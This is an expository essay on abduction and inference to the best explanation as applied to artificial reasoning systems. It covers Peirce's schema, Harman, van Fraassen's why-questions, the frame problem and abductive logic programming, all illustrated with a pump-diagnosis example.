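# Abduction and inference to the best explanation in artificial reasoning systems

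## Abduction, inference to the best explanation and instrumental reasoning

Abduction is reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. A doctor does this when inferring a disease from a patient's symptoms, as does a mechanic when inferring a worn part from a noise. Early in the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the orbit predicted by Newton's theory of gravitation. Rather than conclude that Newton was wrong, John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier independently proposed that an undiscovered eighth planet was responsible, and observers soon found Neptune. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) treats this as a standard case, in which the falsehood of Newton's theory seemed a poor explanation of one discrepancy because the theory had succeeded so often.

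Inference to the best explanation is the step in this process at which someone comes to believe a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Philosophers have argued about this step since the 1960s, mostly with human reasoners in mind. Artificial systems raise a further difficulty because they normally work towards goals that their designers or users have given them. Inquiry seems to need a purpose, in that somebody has to find a fact puzzling and want the answer. Whether given goals can supply that purpose depends on what abduction involves and on what counts as a purpose.

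### One case, three kinds of inference

Suppose Tim and Harry had a terrible row that ended their friendship, and an acquaintance has just seen them jogging together. The natural conclusion is that they have made up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy opens its entry on abduction with this example, which, with small additions, can illustrate all three kinds of inference that philosophers usually distinguish.

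A deduction about the pair might start from the premises that every member of the running club has paid this year's fee and that Tim is a member. If both are true, Tim must have paid. An induction, in the narrow sense, would need statistics. If someone had counted joggers in the park and found that nine pairs in ten were friends, the count would support the conclusion that Tim and Harry are probably friends, without any need to explain why they were out running. Someone who hears the acquaintance's report has no such count and reasons by abduction instead, inferring that the two former friends have reconciled because this explains their jogging together better than anything else that comes to mind.

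Induction and abduction both reach conclusions that go beyond their premises, so both can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Abduction differs from induction in appealing to explanation, though it may also use statistics. For example, someone who has seen many grey elephants and none of any other colour may infer that all elephants are grey because that would best explain why all the ones they saw were grey.

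If the hearer then learns that Tim and Harry used to be business partners and still have money matters to settle, reconciliation is no longer clearly the best explanation of the jog, because two ex-partners might combine an unavoidable conversation with their daily exercise. The hearer should withdraw the conclusion, even though none of the original premises has turned out to be false. In deduction, new premises never undo a conclusion. If the two premises about the club entail that Tim has paid, they still entail it when any other premise is added. Logicians call this property monotonicity, and abduction lacks it, as does induction. An abductive conclusion rests on a comparison among the explanations in view, and a new fact can introduce a rival or strengthen one that had looked weak.

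Further facts can also undo the defeat, as an imagined case in *Inference to the Best Explanation* by the American philosopher Gilbert Harman (1973) suggests. A library detective watches Tom, a man he knows well, steal a book. Tom's mother then testifies that Tom was thousands of miles away and has an identical twin. If the detective heard only this, he would no longer be justified in believing that Tom was the thief. If he also learned that the mother was a notorious liar and had made the twin up, he could reasonably go back to his first opinion.

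### Peirce's schema

The word "abduction" comes from Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), the American pragmatist, who worked on the idea for about fifty years and changed his mind about it more than once. His best-known statement of it dates from a Harvard lecture of 1903, *Abduction and Perceptual Judgments*. Lightly reworded, the inference has this form:

- Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
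- If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
- So there is reason to suspect A.

C is the explanandum, the fact to be explained, and A is a hypothesis that would explain C if it were true. Dellsén's *Abductive Reasoning in Science* (2024) gives an example from the history of chemistry. A burning object goes out as soon as it is put in a vacuum. Antoine Lavoisier held that burning is a process in which a substance combines with oxygen. If he was right, the object should go out, so there is reason to suspect that he was. But the rival theory, that burning things release a substance called phlogiston into the surrounding air, explains the fact equally well, since a vacuum contains no air to take up the phlogiston. The two theories contradict each other, yet anyone who read the schema as permission to believe A would have to believe both. Dellsén takes this as a sign that Peirce did not intend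 a rule of inference at all, or intended at most a very weak one.

Harry Frankfurt raised a different difficulty in 1958. Peirce had written that abduction is the only logical operation that introduces new ideas, yet A already appears in the second line of the schema, so anyone using it must already have thought of A. Frankfurt then considered reading the schema as a filter that selects which of the hypotheses already proposed deserve testing. He rejected this too, because infinitely many hypotheses can account for any given fact and the filter would let them all through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* suggests on Peirce's behalf that "a matter of course" may mean that A explains C satisfactorily, which is a stronger condition than A's merely entailing C, and that perhaps only a handful of hypotheses meet it. This reply seems reasonable, but it still gives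 the chemist no way to choose between oxygen and phlogiston based on the vacuum alone.

### Harman's comparison

Harman addressed the problem of choice in a short 1965 paper, "The Inference to the Best Explanation". In a passage quoted by Dellsén, he describes inferring that a hypothesis is true from the premise that it "would provide a 'better' explanation for the evidence than would any other hypothesis". Harman's premise compares A with its rivals, whereas Peirce's concerned A by itself. Harman's conclusion is also stronger, since his reasoner believes A where Peirce's only suspects it. Harman added that the inference is warranted only if one can reject the rivals. He said that an explanation may be better because it is simpler, is more plausible, explains more or is less ad hoc, but that he would not analyse these considerations further. Philosophers now call such features explanatory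 virtues, and later writers have tried to turn Harman's sketch into exact rules.

*Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, a book chapter about Harman's paper, points out that the paper's main thesis concerns enumerative induction, the step from "all observed As are Bs" to "all As are Bs". Harman held that where this step is warranted, it is warranted because the generalisation best explains the observations. If he was right, much of what textbooks call induction is abduction with the explanatory part left unstated, and the three kinds of inference are less distinct than the jogger example suggests.

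The same chapter cautions that Harman described when an inference to an explanation is warranted, and it does not follow that people who make such inferences have first considered the rivals. Peirce once landed in a Turkish province, saw a man riding under a canopy held by four horsemen, and took him for the governor. The story mentions no rival hypothesis. Experimenters, too, often propose an explanation first and consider rivals afterwards. For example, a critic may suggest that a rat found its way through a maze by following a scent. The experimenters can sometimes answer that they cleaned the maze between trials, but otherwise they may have to admit that they should run another experiment. A person or a machine can therefore arrive at the right explanation before doing what would justify believing it, so anyone assessing a reasoner has to check both whether the explanation is right and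 whether the reasoner has justified it.

### How one word came to cover two jobs

In present-day philosophy, "abduction" can mean producing hypotheses or justifying them. The ambiguity goes back to Peirce's own work in 1903. In one passage from that year he calls abduction the process of forming explanatory hypotheses, and in the Harvard lecture he calls it the operation of adopting one. In *Lowell Lecture VIII* he uses the word for "any mode or degree of acceptance of a proposition as a truth" on the ground that known facts would follow, certainly or probably, if the proposition were true. He also admits in that lecture that he had confused abduction with a variety of induction in an earlier paper.

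Mohammadian, in *Abduction*, reads Peirce's mature theory as having two phases. The inquirer first generates hypotheses and then ranks them to decide which to test first, partly by the cost of testing. A high rank is not evidence that a hypothesis is true. "Abduction commits us to nothing", Peirce wrote; it only puts a hypothesis on the list of cases to try. Philosophers now distinguish pursuing a hypothesis, which is working on it without yet believing it, from accepting it, which is treating it as true in belief or action. Peirce's ranking is about pursuit. He assigned the remaining steps to the other two kinds of inference. The inquirer uses deduction to derive predictions from the hypothesis and then tests them, which Peirce called induction.

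On Mohammadian's account, philosophy of science dropped the generating phase in the 1930s. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach, a leading logical empiricist, separated the context of discovery, in which a scientist hits on a theory, from the context of justification, in which evidence has to support it. He assigned discovery to psychology. The distinction made an early appearance in his reply to a critical review by Ernest Nagel, who had invoked Peirce's views on testing. Reichenbach complained there that Peirce's remarks on abduction mixed up the two contexts, but this complaint did not apply to Nagel's use of Peirce. Logical empiricists adopted the division, which left philosophers of science with justification as their subject. When Harman wrote in 1965 that his inference "corresponds approximately" to what others had called abduction, he applied Peirce's word to the part of the process that philosophers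 still studied. By 1983 Ian Hacking was writing as if abduction were just Peirce's name for inference to the best explanation.

Some Peirce scholars regard this as a plain error. Campos, in *On the distinction between Peirce's abduction and Lipton's Inference* (2011), argues that Peirce was describing how people generate hypotheses and that nobody should treat his account as a forerunner of inference to the best explanation. Mcauliffe (2015), in *How did Abduction Get Confused with Inference to the Best Explanation?*, likewise holds that philosophers of science have cited Peirce falsely. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* answers that "corresponds approximately" is a modest claim and that a precursor need not be identical to its successor. The Lowell definition also counts against the stricter scholars, because accepting a proposition "as a truth" is much closer to justification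 than to guessing. They have a stronger case about comparison, since Peirce never refers to a best explanation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes.

The two uses are compatible if "abduction" names the whole process of choosing what to explain, producing and ranking candidate explanations, testing them, and accepting one. "Inference to the best explanation" then names the step in which the reasoner takes a hypothesis to be true, or probably true, because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. The terms have these meanings from here on.

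### Instrumental reasoning and expected utility

Instrumental reasoning is working out suitable means to a given end. A final goal is one that someone seeks for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one they seek because it helps bring about something else. For most people, catching a train is an instrumental goal.

Instrumental reasoning requires means to fit ends, but it puts no limit on the ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war. If he knows that a certain button will start one, he is coherent in intending to press it. In another of its examples, a woman wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in a bottle is gin. She is equally coherent in mixing it with tonic, but she will not get her drink. So even a reasoner that cares only about its given ends has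 grounds for getting the facts on which its plans depend right.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the word "intelligence" for roughly this capacity, which he describes as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He imagines one system whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and another whose only final goal is to calculate the decimal places of pi forever. Either system would routinely change its instrumental goals as it learned more, but would have reason to keep its final goal. Bostrom takes no stand on whether such a system would be rational in a fuller sense, and he argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle accompany almost any final goal. Intelligence in his sense may include a fair amount of abduction, because it includes prediction, and predicting what a broken machine will do next often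 requires knowing what broke. The definition alone does not settle whether a system limited to instrumental reasoning could carry out the whole process of abduction.

Decision theory makes the choice of means exact. The expected utility of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *o* if the agent takes action *a*, and U(*o*) measures how well that outcome serves the agent's goals. Under the theory, the agent should choose the action with the highest total.

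Much of what follows uses the example of a pump that has stopped because of exactly one of three faults: a worn bearing, a tripped breaker (the safety switch that cuts the power when the current runs too high) or a blocked inlet. The priors, which are the probabilities of these hypotheses before any evidence from an inspection, are 0.2 for a worn bearing, 0.5 for a tripped breaker and 0.3 for a blocked inlet.

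Each fault would make the stoppage a matter of course, so Peirce's schema gives reason to suspect all three. A tripped breaker is the most probable cause, but there is an even chance that the fault lies elsewhere. If a technician finds that the breaker has not tripped, that explanation is ruled out and the blocked inlet becomes the most probable cause, at 0.3 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6. Learning of the money matters between Tim and Harry had a similar effect.

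Suppose the technician has time for one repair, each repair cures only its own fault, and the only goal is to get the pump running. If success scores 1 and failure 0, resetting the breaker has an expected utility of 0.5, clearing the inlet 0.3 and replacing the bearing 0.2, so the breaker comes first. If the owner's only goal is instead to catch a worn bearing before its warranty expires tonight, the probabilities stay the same, but opening the bearing housing has an expected utility of 0.2 and the other two actions have 0. The technician should then check the bearing first, even though it is the least probable fault.

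### What "abduction requires a purpose" can mean

The statement that abduction requires a prior purpose covers at least three claims, which differ a great deal in strength:

1. Some purpose must already be in place.
2. That purpose must include truth for its own sake.
3. The reasoner must be able to choose or revise its final goals.

An instrumental reasoner is a system that finds means to final goals that come from outside and does not choose or revise those goals. By definition, such a system meets the first claim, that inquiry has to start from some interest. For example, a diagnostic program with the goal of keeping the water flowing has that purpose before the pump stops. The first claim therefore cannot show that instrumental reasoners are unable to perform abduction. An argument for that conclusion has to appeal to the pursuit of truth for its own sake or to the freedom to choose goals.

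Those two demands are independent. Designers could give a system truth as a final goal and no means of dropping it, while a system with complete freedom over its goals might adopt none that concern truth. Each demand therefore needs its own argument, and a counterexample to one does not refute the other.

Even someone who rejects both must still decide whether any assigned goal will do. If the owner tells the diagnostic program to get the water flowing again, it could switch on a standby pump without anyone learning what went wrong with the first one. If told to write a report that the insurer will accept, it could succeed with a plausible story, true or false. Only an instruction to find out which of the three faults stopped the pump requires the correct answer. In all three cases the owner chose the goal and the program reasons instrumentally, so the difference must come from what the goal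 requires. A defender of truth for its own sake would have to explain what is missing when a program finds the real fault because its owner wants the pump mended.

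## Choosing what needs explaining

In all three cases the owner had already chosen the stopped pump as the thing to explain. A diagnostic program that monitors a pumping station receives much more data. It may log the water temperature, the supply voltage and the pitch of the motor every second. Nearly every reading has causes the program does not know, and it cannot look for all of them.

People are in the same position. Woods, in *Abduction and Inference to the Best Explanation*, imagines a man called Fred who comes home at five one December afternoon and finds his back door wide open. Fred cannot ignore the open door, but it doesn't trouble him that he also doesn't know the population of Montenegro, which he could look up on his phone in a moment.

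### Surprise, failure and other people's questions

Peirce's schema begins with a surprising fact, which Woods takes to mean one that departs from what normally happens. For example, Fred would be surprised to come home to an open door if he had never before failed to close it and his wife always got home after him. A common measure of surprise is how improbable the fact was, given what the reasoner believed. In bits, the surprise of a fact with probability P is −log₂ P. If a pump fails on one day in a thousand, a failure carries about 10 bits of surprise and an ordinary day carries almost none.

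Low probability alone does not make a fact seem to need explaining. Any particular sequence of twenty tosses of a fair coin has a probability of about one in a million, yet most people would inspect the coin after twenty heads in a row and not after a mixed sequence. A two-headed coin would always produce twenty heads, whereas no comparably plausible hypothesis predicts the mixed sequence. So whether a fact seems to need explaining can depend on already having some idea of what might explain it.

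What needs explaining also depends on how much the reasoner expects of its theories. In the nineteenth century, the slow turning of Mercury's orbit differed from the Newtonian prediction by 43 arcseconds a century, or little more than a hundredth of a degree. Only someone with a very precise theory could find this surprising. Leverrier, who had correctly predicted the existence of Neptune, proposed another unseen planet in 1859 and called it Vulcan. Astronomers never confirmed it, and in 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the discrepancy without it.

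When a plan fails, the facts that need explaining are those that affect the goal, whether or not they are surprising. If the pump stopped every Monday, another Monday stoppage would surprise nobody, but an owner who wanted a steady supply of water would still want to know the reason. AI researchers have long tried to build this kind of response into machines. For example, in *Goal Substitution in Response to Surprises*, Bobrow, Brinn and colleagues (2013) studied how agents in complex, unfamiliar environments might learn from and respond to surprises in the middle of a task. Agents built on language models now routinely do a simple version of this. When a command fails, the error message goes back into the model's input, and the model suggests a cause and tries again.

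Often a user chooses what needs explaining by asking a question. The system may still have to work out what the user means, because a question like "Why did the pump stop?" can be asking several different things.

### Why-questions and contrasts

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in *The Scientific Image* (1980), treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. He identifies the question with three things, written together as Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩:

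- P is the topic, the proposition that the questioner wants explained.
- X is the contrast class, a set of alternatives that includes P.
- R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of thing counts as a reason.

A direct answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". It is true if P and A are true, the other members of X are false, and A bears the relation R to the topic P and its contrasts. R can differ even when the topic is the same. Suppose someone at a power station asks why a conductor is warped. They may want to know the events that led up to the warping, such as moisture condensing in a switch. If they already know those, they may want the standing conditions that allowed the events to have this effect, such as a strong magnetic field. Or they may think, perhaps mistakenly, that the warping serves some function, and want to know what it is.

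Some why-questions should be rejected. Kepler thought an adequate theory of the heavens should explain why there are exactly six planets, but Newton declined to explain it. On van Fraassen's account, a why-question presupposes that its topic is true, and the claim that there are exactly six planets proved false when astronomers found a seventh. A why-question also presupposes that some relevant answer is true. Cani (2016) notes in *The Pragmatics of explanation* that physics gives the probability that a uranium atom will decay but cannot explain why a particular atom decayed now rather than later. Anyone who accepts this physics should therefore reject the question.

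The right explanation of an event can depend on what the event is being contrasted with. Lipton's *Making a Difference* discusses a famine in India that a peasant explains by the drought and a World Health Organization official explains by the government's failure to stock enough food. The two need not disagree, because the drought explains why there is a famine this year and not in other years, and the lack of reserves explains why there is one in India and not in other countries.

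Suppose the pump's inlet is blocked. A storm last night washed leaves into the reservoir that feeds both this pump and the one beside it, and this pump's inlet screen has been missing for months.

| | This pump, yesterday | This pump, today | The pump beside it, today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves in the water | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inlet screen missing | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pump stopped | No | Yes | No |

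The leaves explain why the pump stopped today and not yesterday, since the screen was missing on both days. The missing screen explains why this pump stopped and not the one beside it, since both pumps had leaves in their water. Lipton's rule is roughly that an explanation of a contrast must cite a cause that is present where the effect occurred and has no counterpart where it did not. He models this on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an experimenter looks for a cause by comparing two cases alike in every respect but one.

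Lipton's rule improves on a suggestion by David Lewis, who held that explaining why E happened rather than F requires a cause of E that would not have been a cause of F. Lewis explained why he went to Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 by citing his invitation from Monash. If Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would no longer explain his choice, but it would still pass Lewis's test, because it would not have caused a trip to Oxford. Lipton's rule correctly rejects that explanation. Lipton admits that his rule is incomplete, because real cases usually differ in several ways and some have no second case to compare. For example, a rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no second thermometer in which the temperature failed to rise.

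The choice of contrast also affects what the reasoner can find out. If two pumps share a breaker and only one has stopped, the breaker cannot have tripped. A technician who asks why this pump stopped and its neighbour didn't can rule out the breaker at once, while one who compares today with yesterday may overlook that evidence.

### Can anything explain anything?

If context supplies the relevance relation R, a questioner with odd enough interests might seem able to make any fact an explanation of any other. Kitcher and Salmon (1987) pressed this objection in *Van Fraassen on Explanation*. Formally, R can be any relation, so one can define it to hold only of a single true proposition, which then becomes the only possible answer. In their example, the question is why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on some other day that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence.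 A true description of the positions of the stars and planets then counts as a relevant answer, and requiring answers to be true does not exclude it.

Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, reply that van Fraassen restricts relevance twice. Accepted science determines which factors are eligible, and the questioner's interests then determine which of those are relevant. Present science recognises no astral influence, so the question about Kennedy should be rejected, as Kitcher and Salmon also recommend. The reply interprets van Fraassen correctly, since he states both restrictions in his book.

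Kitcher and Salmon also argue that any adequate restriction will commit van Fraassen to a claim he denies, that theories can have an objective merit beyond fitting what people observe. Lloyd and Anderson answer that the only way to find out which relations are objective is to consult accepted theories. That seems right about practice, but a community that accepted astrology would then have no grounds for rejecting the question about Kennedy, and most people would still want to say that the astrological answer was wrong.

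The pump example does not require resolving this dispute, because both sides agree that interests determine the question and something else determines the answer. The owner's concerns can settle whether the explanation cites the leaves or the missing screen, but they cannot make a working bearing the reason the pump stopped. A program that relies on a false theory of how pumps work may start with the right question and still search for the answer in the wrong place, and changing its goal would not correct the theory.

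### Starting from a target

Dov Gabbay and John Woods put the question into the first line of their model of abduction, which they developed in *The Reach of Abduction* (2005). They begin with what they call an ignorance problem: an agent wants to know something and cannot answer with what it knows. As Woods (2007) sets it out in *Ignorance and Semantic Tableaux*, the model runs roughly as follows:

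1. The agent sets a target, T, which it needs knowledge to reach.
2. What the agent knows, K, does not reach T.
3. Nor does K*, its knowledge after it has looked up whatever is within easy reach.
4. A hypothesis, H, does not reach T by itself.
5. If H were true, K revised by adding H would reach T.
6. K with H added meets some further conditions.
7. So the agent may conjecture H.
8. The agent decides to use H provisionally as a premise in further reasoning.

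For the technician, T is knowing which of the three faults stopped the pump, and K includes the priors. K* includes what a glance at the breaker panel would show. If the breaker has tripped, the technician knows the answer and does not need abduction. If it has not, the technician may conjecture that the inlet is blocked and start clearing it. Woods says that experimental scientists often stop at line 7 and test the hypothesis instead of relying on it. He considers the conditions in line 6 perhaps the hardest open problem in the logic of abduction, and suspects that they concern relevance and plausibility.

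Someone with an ignorance problem can also acquire the missing knowledge or give up the target. Unlike these options, abduction gives the agent a basis for action while leaving the agent ignorant. In the story, burglars had cut through a basement window, but Fred did not know that anyone had broken in when he rang the police at 5:05, a minute after seeing the door. Woods therefore calls abduction "ignorance-preserving". He uses "abduction" more narrowly than this report does, leaving out final acceptance.

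Woods contrasts this with a more widely used family of logical models, which start with a true sentence E that K does not entail and look for an H that, added to K, would entail E. A sentence stating the exact supply voltage at noon qualifies as E just as well as one reporting the stoppage. Whoever applies these models must therefore choose E, whereas Gabbay and Woods's target makes that choice part of the reasoning.

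Lines 2 to 8 depend only on what the target is, so they apply just as well if the pump's owner set it, even though "the agent sets a target" may suggest that the agent has to choose it freely. Woods does say, however, that a target should reflect the agent's interests and circumstances.

### The frame problem

Once a reasoner has chosen what to explain, it must still work out which of its beliefs are relevant. Fred knows that his son Pete was born in August, but he never thinks of this when reasoning about the door. The problem is how he leaves this belief out without first considering it.

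A narrower version of this difficulty arose in early AI. Lormand's *Frame Problem* (1998) traces it to the situation calculus, a logical notation for a changing world. A programmer would write axioms stating, for example, that pressing a switch changes whether a lamp is lit and that selling the lamp changes who owns it. But these axioms do not entail that pressing the switch leaves the owner the same. If each non-change needed its own axiom, a system with 100 actions and 1,000 properties could need nearly 100,000 extra axioms. Logicians later found economical ways of saying that things stay as they are unless something changes them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

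Philosophers had meanwhile begun using the name "frame problem" for a wider difficulty. Daniel Dennett asked in 1978 how a creature with many beliefs could keep them roughly true to the world as it acted, and Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to re-evaluate. *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?* (Chow, 2013) distinguishes six forms that the difficulty has since taken. In a related sense, a reasoner's frame is the set of considerations it treats as relevant to its problem. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon use frames in this sense to argue about whether an intelligent system must be able to question its goals.

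Fodor then argued that abduction was beyond the kind of computation that most cognitive scientists had in mind. On the classical view, a computer manipulates symbols according to their local properties, roughly their shapes. Collins (2001) compares this with a vending machine, which reacts to the size, shape and density of a fifty-pence piece but not to its value. Abduction, however, depends on global properties, which a belief has only in relation to the reasoner's other beliefs. Clarke's *The Mind Almost Works That Way* lists Fodor's examples as simplicity, relevance, strength and centrality.

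Two technicians are considering the hypothesis that a bearing is worn. One believes that nobody has greased it for a year. The other believes that a colleague fitted a new one last week, so to accept the hypothesis, this technician would also have to suppose that the part was defective or the colleague was mistaken. The same sentence therefore complicates the second technician's beliefs much more. A process that reacted only to the sentence itself would miss this difference, while one that compared the sentence with every other belief might detect it but would apparently take far too long.

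*Yes, it does*, a reply to Fodor, separates the problem of how a computer can be sensitive to global properties at all from the problem of how it can find what is relevant in a reasonable time.

The sensitivity problem looks like the less serious of the two. A program can take a whole set of beliefs as input and calculate, for example, how many extra assumptions a hypothesis would require. Each step is local, but the result depends on the whole set. Pinker adds, in *So How Does the Mind Work?*, that Fodor was attacking the idea that the mind has the architecture of a Turing machine, the simple device Alan Turing used to define computation. Someone can believe that the mind computes, Pinker says, without accepting that idea.

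Time is a greater concern, but how much it matters depends on the property. Comparing every pair among 1,000 beliefs takes about half a million comparisons, which a computer can do easily. Examining every subset would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, which no computer could finish.

The usual answer is that reasoners rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that save effort at the risk of error. A technician might look first at whatever changed since the pump last worked, then at whatever failed last time. Fodor's defenders can object that a reasoner must judge which heuristic suits the problem, and that this judgement is itself abductive. The objection has force if the reasoner must always choose its heuristics by reasoning, but a cue can also trigger a heuristic directly, as the sight of an open door can bring burglars to mind. Such a system will sometimes overlook the fact that matters, but people do too,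 and it isn't clear that they assess the global properties of their beliefs as thoroughly as Fodor's argument requires.

Neural networks can instead learn from examples what is relevant. Most current language models are transformers, networks that calculate, for each word or fragment of a word in the input, how much weight to give to the words before it. Training adjusts the numbers that produce these weights, so nobody has to write rules for them, and the network repeats the calculation through many layers. If the input includes a logbook entry about a new bearing, the entry can change how the model handles the hypothesis that the bearing is worn, even when the two are pages apart. Because the arithmetic is local at every step, transformers are a working counterexample to the claim that local computation cannot respond to context as a whole.

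However, a network can respond to the whole context and still assess it wrongly. It might be sensitive to every entry in the logbook but give too much weight to the latest one. It also cannot take account of a fact that it neither received as input nor learned in training, unless it searches for it. Fodor's argument therefore identifies something that any particular machine may do badly, but it does not show that machines are incapable of abduction.

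### What a given goal can supply

Van Fraassen imagines an omniscient being with no particular interests. He argues that it would have all the information to answer any why-question, but that no why-question would ever arise for it. This is a good argument that abduction needs some purpose, but a program that acts for the pump's owner can use the owner's purpose.

The goal of keeping the water flowing is enough to determine that the stoppage matters and the water temperature usually doesn't. A goal can also determine what to compare the stoppage with. An owner who wants to prevent another stoppage after the next storm has reason to compare today with yesterday, while one deciding whether to service this pump differently from its neighbour has reason to compare the two pumps. If the owner says only "Find out why the pump stopped", the program can infer the useful comparison from what the owner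 is trying to do, or it can ask, and in both cases it is reasoning about how to achieve a goal it was given.

It is harder to decide whether a fact needs explaining when it bears on no current plan. Suppose the motor's pitch rises slightly while the flow stays steady. A program whose only goal concerns the flow has reason to investigate if it believes that such changes tend to precede breakdowns, but it may lack the experience to know this. Its designers could add the goal of predicting every reading accurately. The pitch would then count as a puzzle, but so would each flicker in the voltage, and the program would again have more puzzles than it could pursue. It would need to estimate which ones were worth the effort, and tests that state no goal can help show how well a system does this unprompted. People have no sure method either. Kepler could not have known that the number of planets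 was the wrong thing to explain, and Leverrier had no guarantee that a discrepancy of 43 arcseconds a century was worth explaining.

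## Generating candidate explanations

The pump example has so far assumed three possible faults. A technician called to a real stoppage has no such list, and a program has one only if somebody supplies it or the program can generate it. A reasoner cannot rank, test or accept a hypothesis it never considered, so how it generates candidates limits every later step.

### Explanation as entailment

Logicians have given the most exact account of this step. Yamamoto, Onishi and Tsuruoka (2018), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Abductive Planning*, state the usual definition. Given background knowledge B and observations O, the task is to find a hypothesis H such that

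- B ∪ H ⊨ O (B and H together entail O), and
- B ∪ H ⊭ ⊥ (B and H together do not entail a contradiction).

Without the consistency condition, any hypothesis that contradicted B would explain everything, because a contradiction entails every statement.

Kakas, Kowalski and Toni, in *The Role of Abduction in Logic Programming*, survey a method that turns the definition into a procedure. In abductive logic programming, a programmer writes down some rules and facts, a list of abducible predicates, which are the kinds of statement the program may assume without proof, and some integrity constraints, which no acceptable hypothesis may violate. Suppose again that two pumps share a breaker and only pump 1 has stopped. The rules and facts might be:

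1. A pump has stopped if its bearing is worn.
2. A pump has stopped if it has no power.
3. A pump has no power if its breaker has tripped.
4. A pump has stopped if its inlet is blocked.
5. Pumps 1 and 2 share a breaker.
6. Pump 2 is running.

The abducibles are worn bearings, tripped breakers and blocked inlets. The only integrity constraint is that no pump is both running and stopped.

The program starts from the observation that pump 1 has stopped and searches backwards for rules with a matching conclusion. Rule 1 matches and requires a worn bearing. The program cannot prove that the bearing is worn, but it may assume so without violating any constraint, so a worn bearing becomes a candidate. Rule 2 requires a loss of power, which is not abducible, so the search continues through rule 3 to a tripped breaker. If the breaker has tripped, however, the same rules entail that pump 2 has stopped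 as well. Pump 2 is running, so the program discards this hypothesis. Rule 4 leads to a blocked inlet, which violates no constraint. The program returns two candidates, a worn bearing and a blocked inlet. The two together would also satisfy the definition, but programmers usually ask for minimal hypotheses, which contain no unnecessary assumptions.

The choice of abducibles depends on what the explanation is for. The search stops at the blocked inlet because the programmer allowed the program to assume one, and that explanation is enough for someone who only wants the pump running again. An owner who wants to prevent the next blockage could add a rule that traces it to leaves and a missing screen, and make those abducible instead. The program can search with either list without having chosen the goal it serves.

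Entailment is only a rough substitute for explanation. If a warning light comes on only when pump 1 stops, then the light being on entails that the pump has stopped, but doesn't explain why it stopped. The program avoids this mistake only if the programmer, who knows that the stopped pump causes the light, leaves the light off the list of abducibles. Entailment can also be too strict. Many pumps run for months on worn bearings, so rule 1 is false, and a more realistic program would attach a probability to it.

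### Explaining and planning with the same search

If the programmer replaces the observation with a goal, the same search produces a plan. Suppose the owner wants water in the tank and the abducibles are actions, such as switching on a standby pump. The program works backwards from the goal to a set of actions that would achieve it. *An Abductive Event Calculus Planner* applies this idea using the event calculus, a logic for describing how events change what is true over time. Its computation closely resembles that of a conventional hand-coded planner. Yamamoto and colleagues describe the starting state and the desired state as if both were observations, so a hypothesis that explains how the first led to the second is a plan. In their example, the explanation for someone having an apple is that they went to a grocery and bought it.

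A system that can find means to given ends may already have the search ability it needs to generate explanations. This counts against the idea that instrumental reasoners lack a special faculty for producing hypotheses, at least when their background knowledge already contains the concepts they need.

It doesn't follow that such a system will judge explanations properly. An agent can make a plan come true by carrying it out, but nothing the technician does this afternoon can change what stopped the pump this morning. Yamamoto and colleagues had to alter the scoring for this reason. Abduction programs normally score a hypothesis by its plausibility, E₀(H). Because they wanted the most promising plan and not the most probable hypothesis, they added a term for the expected reward:

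Eval(H) = E₀(H) + E_R(H)

The planner was tested in a grid world based on Minecraft, where the available ingredients varied and an agent had to judge which dish was worth trying to cook. The planner made the agent's learning considerably more efficient. In diagnosis, the same term would amount to wishful thinking. If the manufacturer paid compensation for worn bearings, a program using the term would favour a worn bearing as the explanation because the owner would profit from one.

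### Other ways to produce candidates

Set-covering diagnosis needs only a table of which hypotheses account for which findings, whereas a logic program needs rules that link causes to effects. *Computational Complexity of Hypothesis Assembly* (Allemang, Tanner and colleagues, 1987) describes the method using RED, a system that identifies antibodies in blood samples from their reactions in laboratory tests. The method starts with a finite set of hypotheses and a function e, which gives the findings that any group of hypotheses can account for. The program then looks for the group that best accounts for the laboratory findings.

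The method is useful when several causes may be at work. Suppose a worn bearing accounts for a stoppage and a grinding noise, while a blocked inlet accounts for a stoppage and low pressure behind the inlet. If the technician finds all three, neither fault covers the findings alone, but the pair does. The simplest version assumes that hypotheses are independent, which means that for any groups S and T,

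e(S ∪ T) = e(S) ∪ e(T)

This holds for the blood tests, where two antibodies together account for every reaction that either accounts for alone. It fails when one cause cancels the effect of another. A worn bearing makes the motor hot, but a tripped breaker lets it cool, so the two together may not account for a hot motor. RED suits a blood bank because it takes the list of possible antibodies as given, and specialists already know which ones to look for.

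Searching over equations or programs requires only building blocks. In symbolic regression, a computer combines variables, numbers and operations into formulas and keeps those that fit the data. If the flow had been falling for weeks before the pump stopped, such a search might find how the flow depended on the hours run and the depth of the reservoir, even if nobody had written that formula down. The result is exact, and the technician can check it against new readings. The search is difficult because there are so many possibilities. Ten symbols can form a trillion strings of length twelve, although most are not valid formulas. A formula can also fit the data without explaining them. AI-Descartes, which Cristina Cornelio and colleagues presented in 2023, therefore combines symbolic regression with a program that checks how well each formula agrees with background theory.

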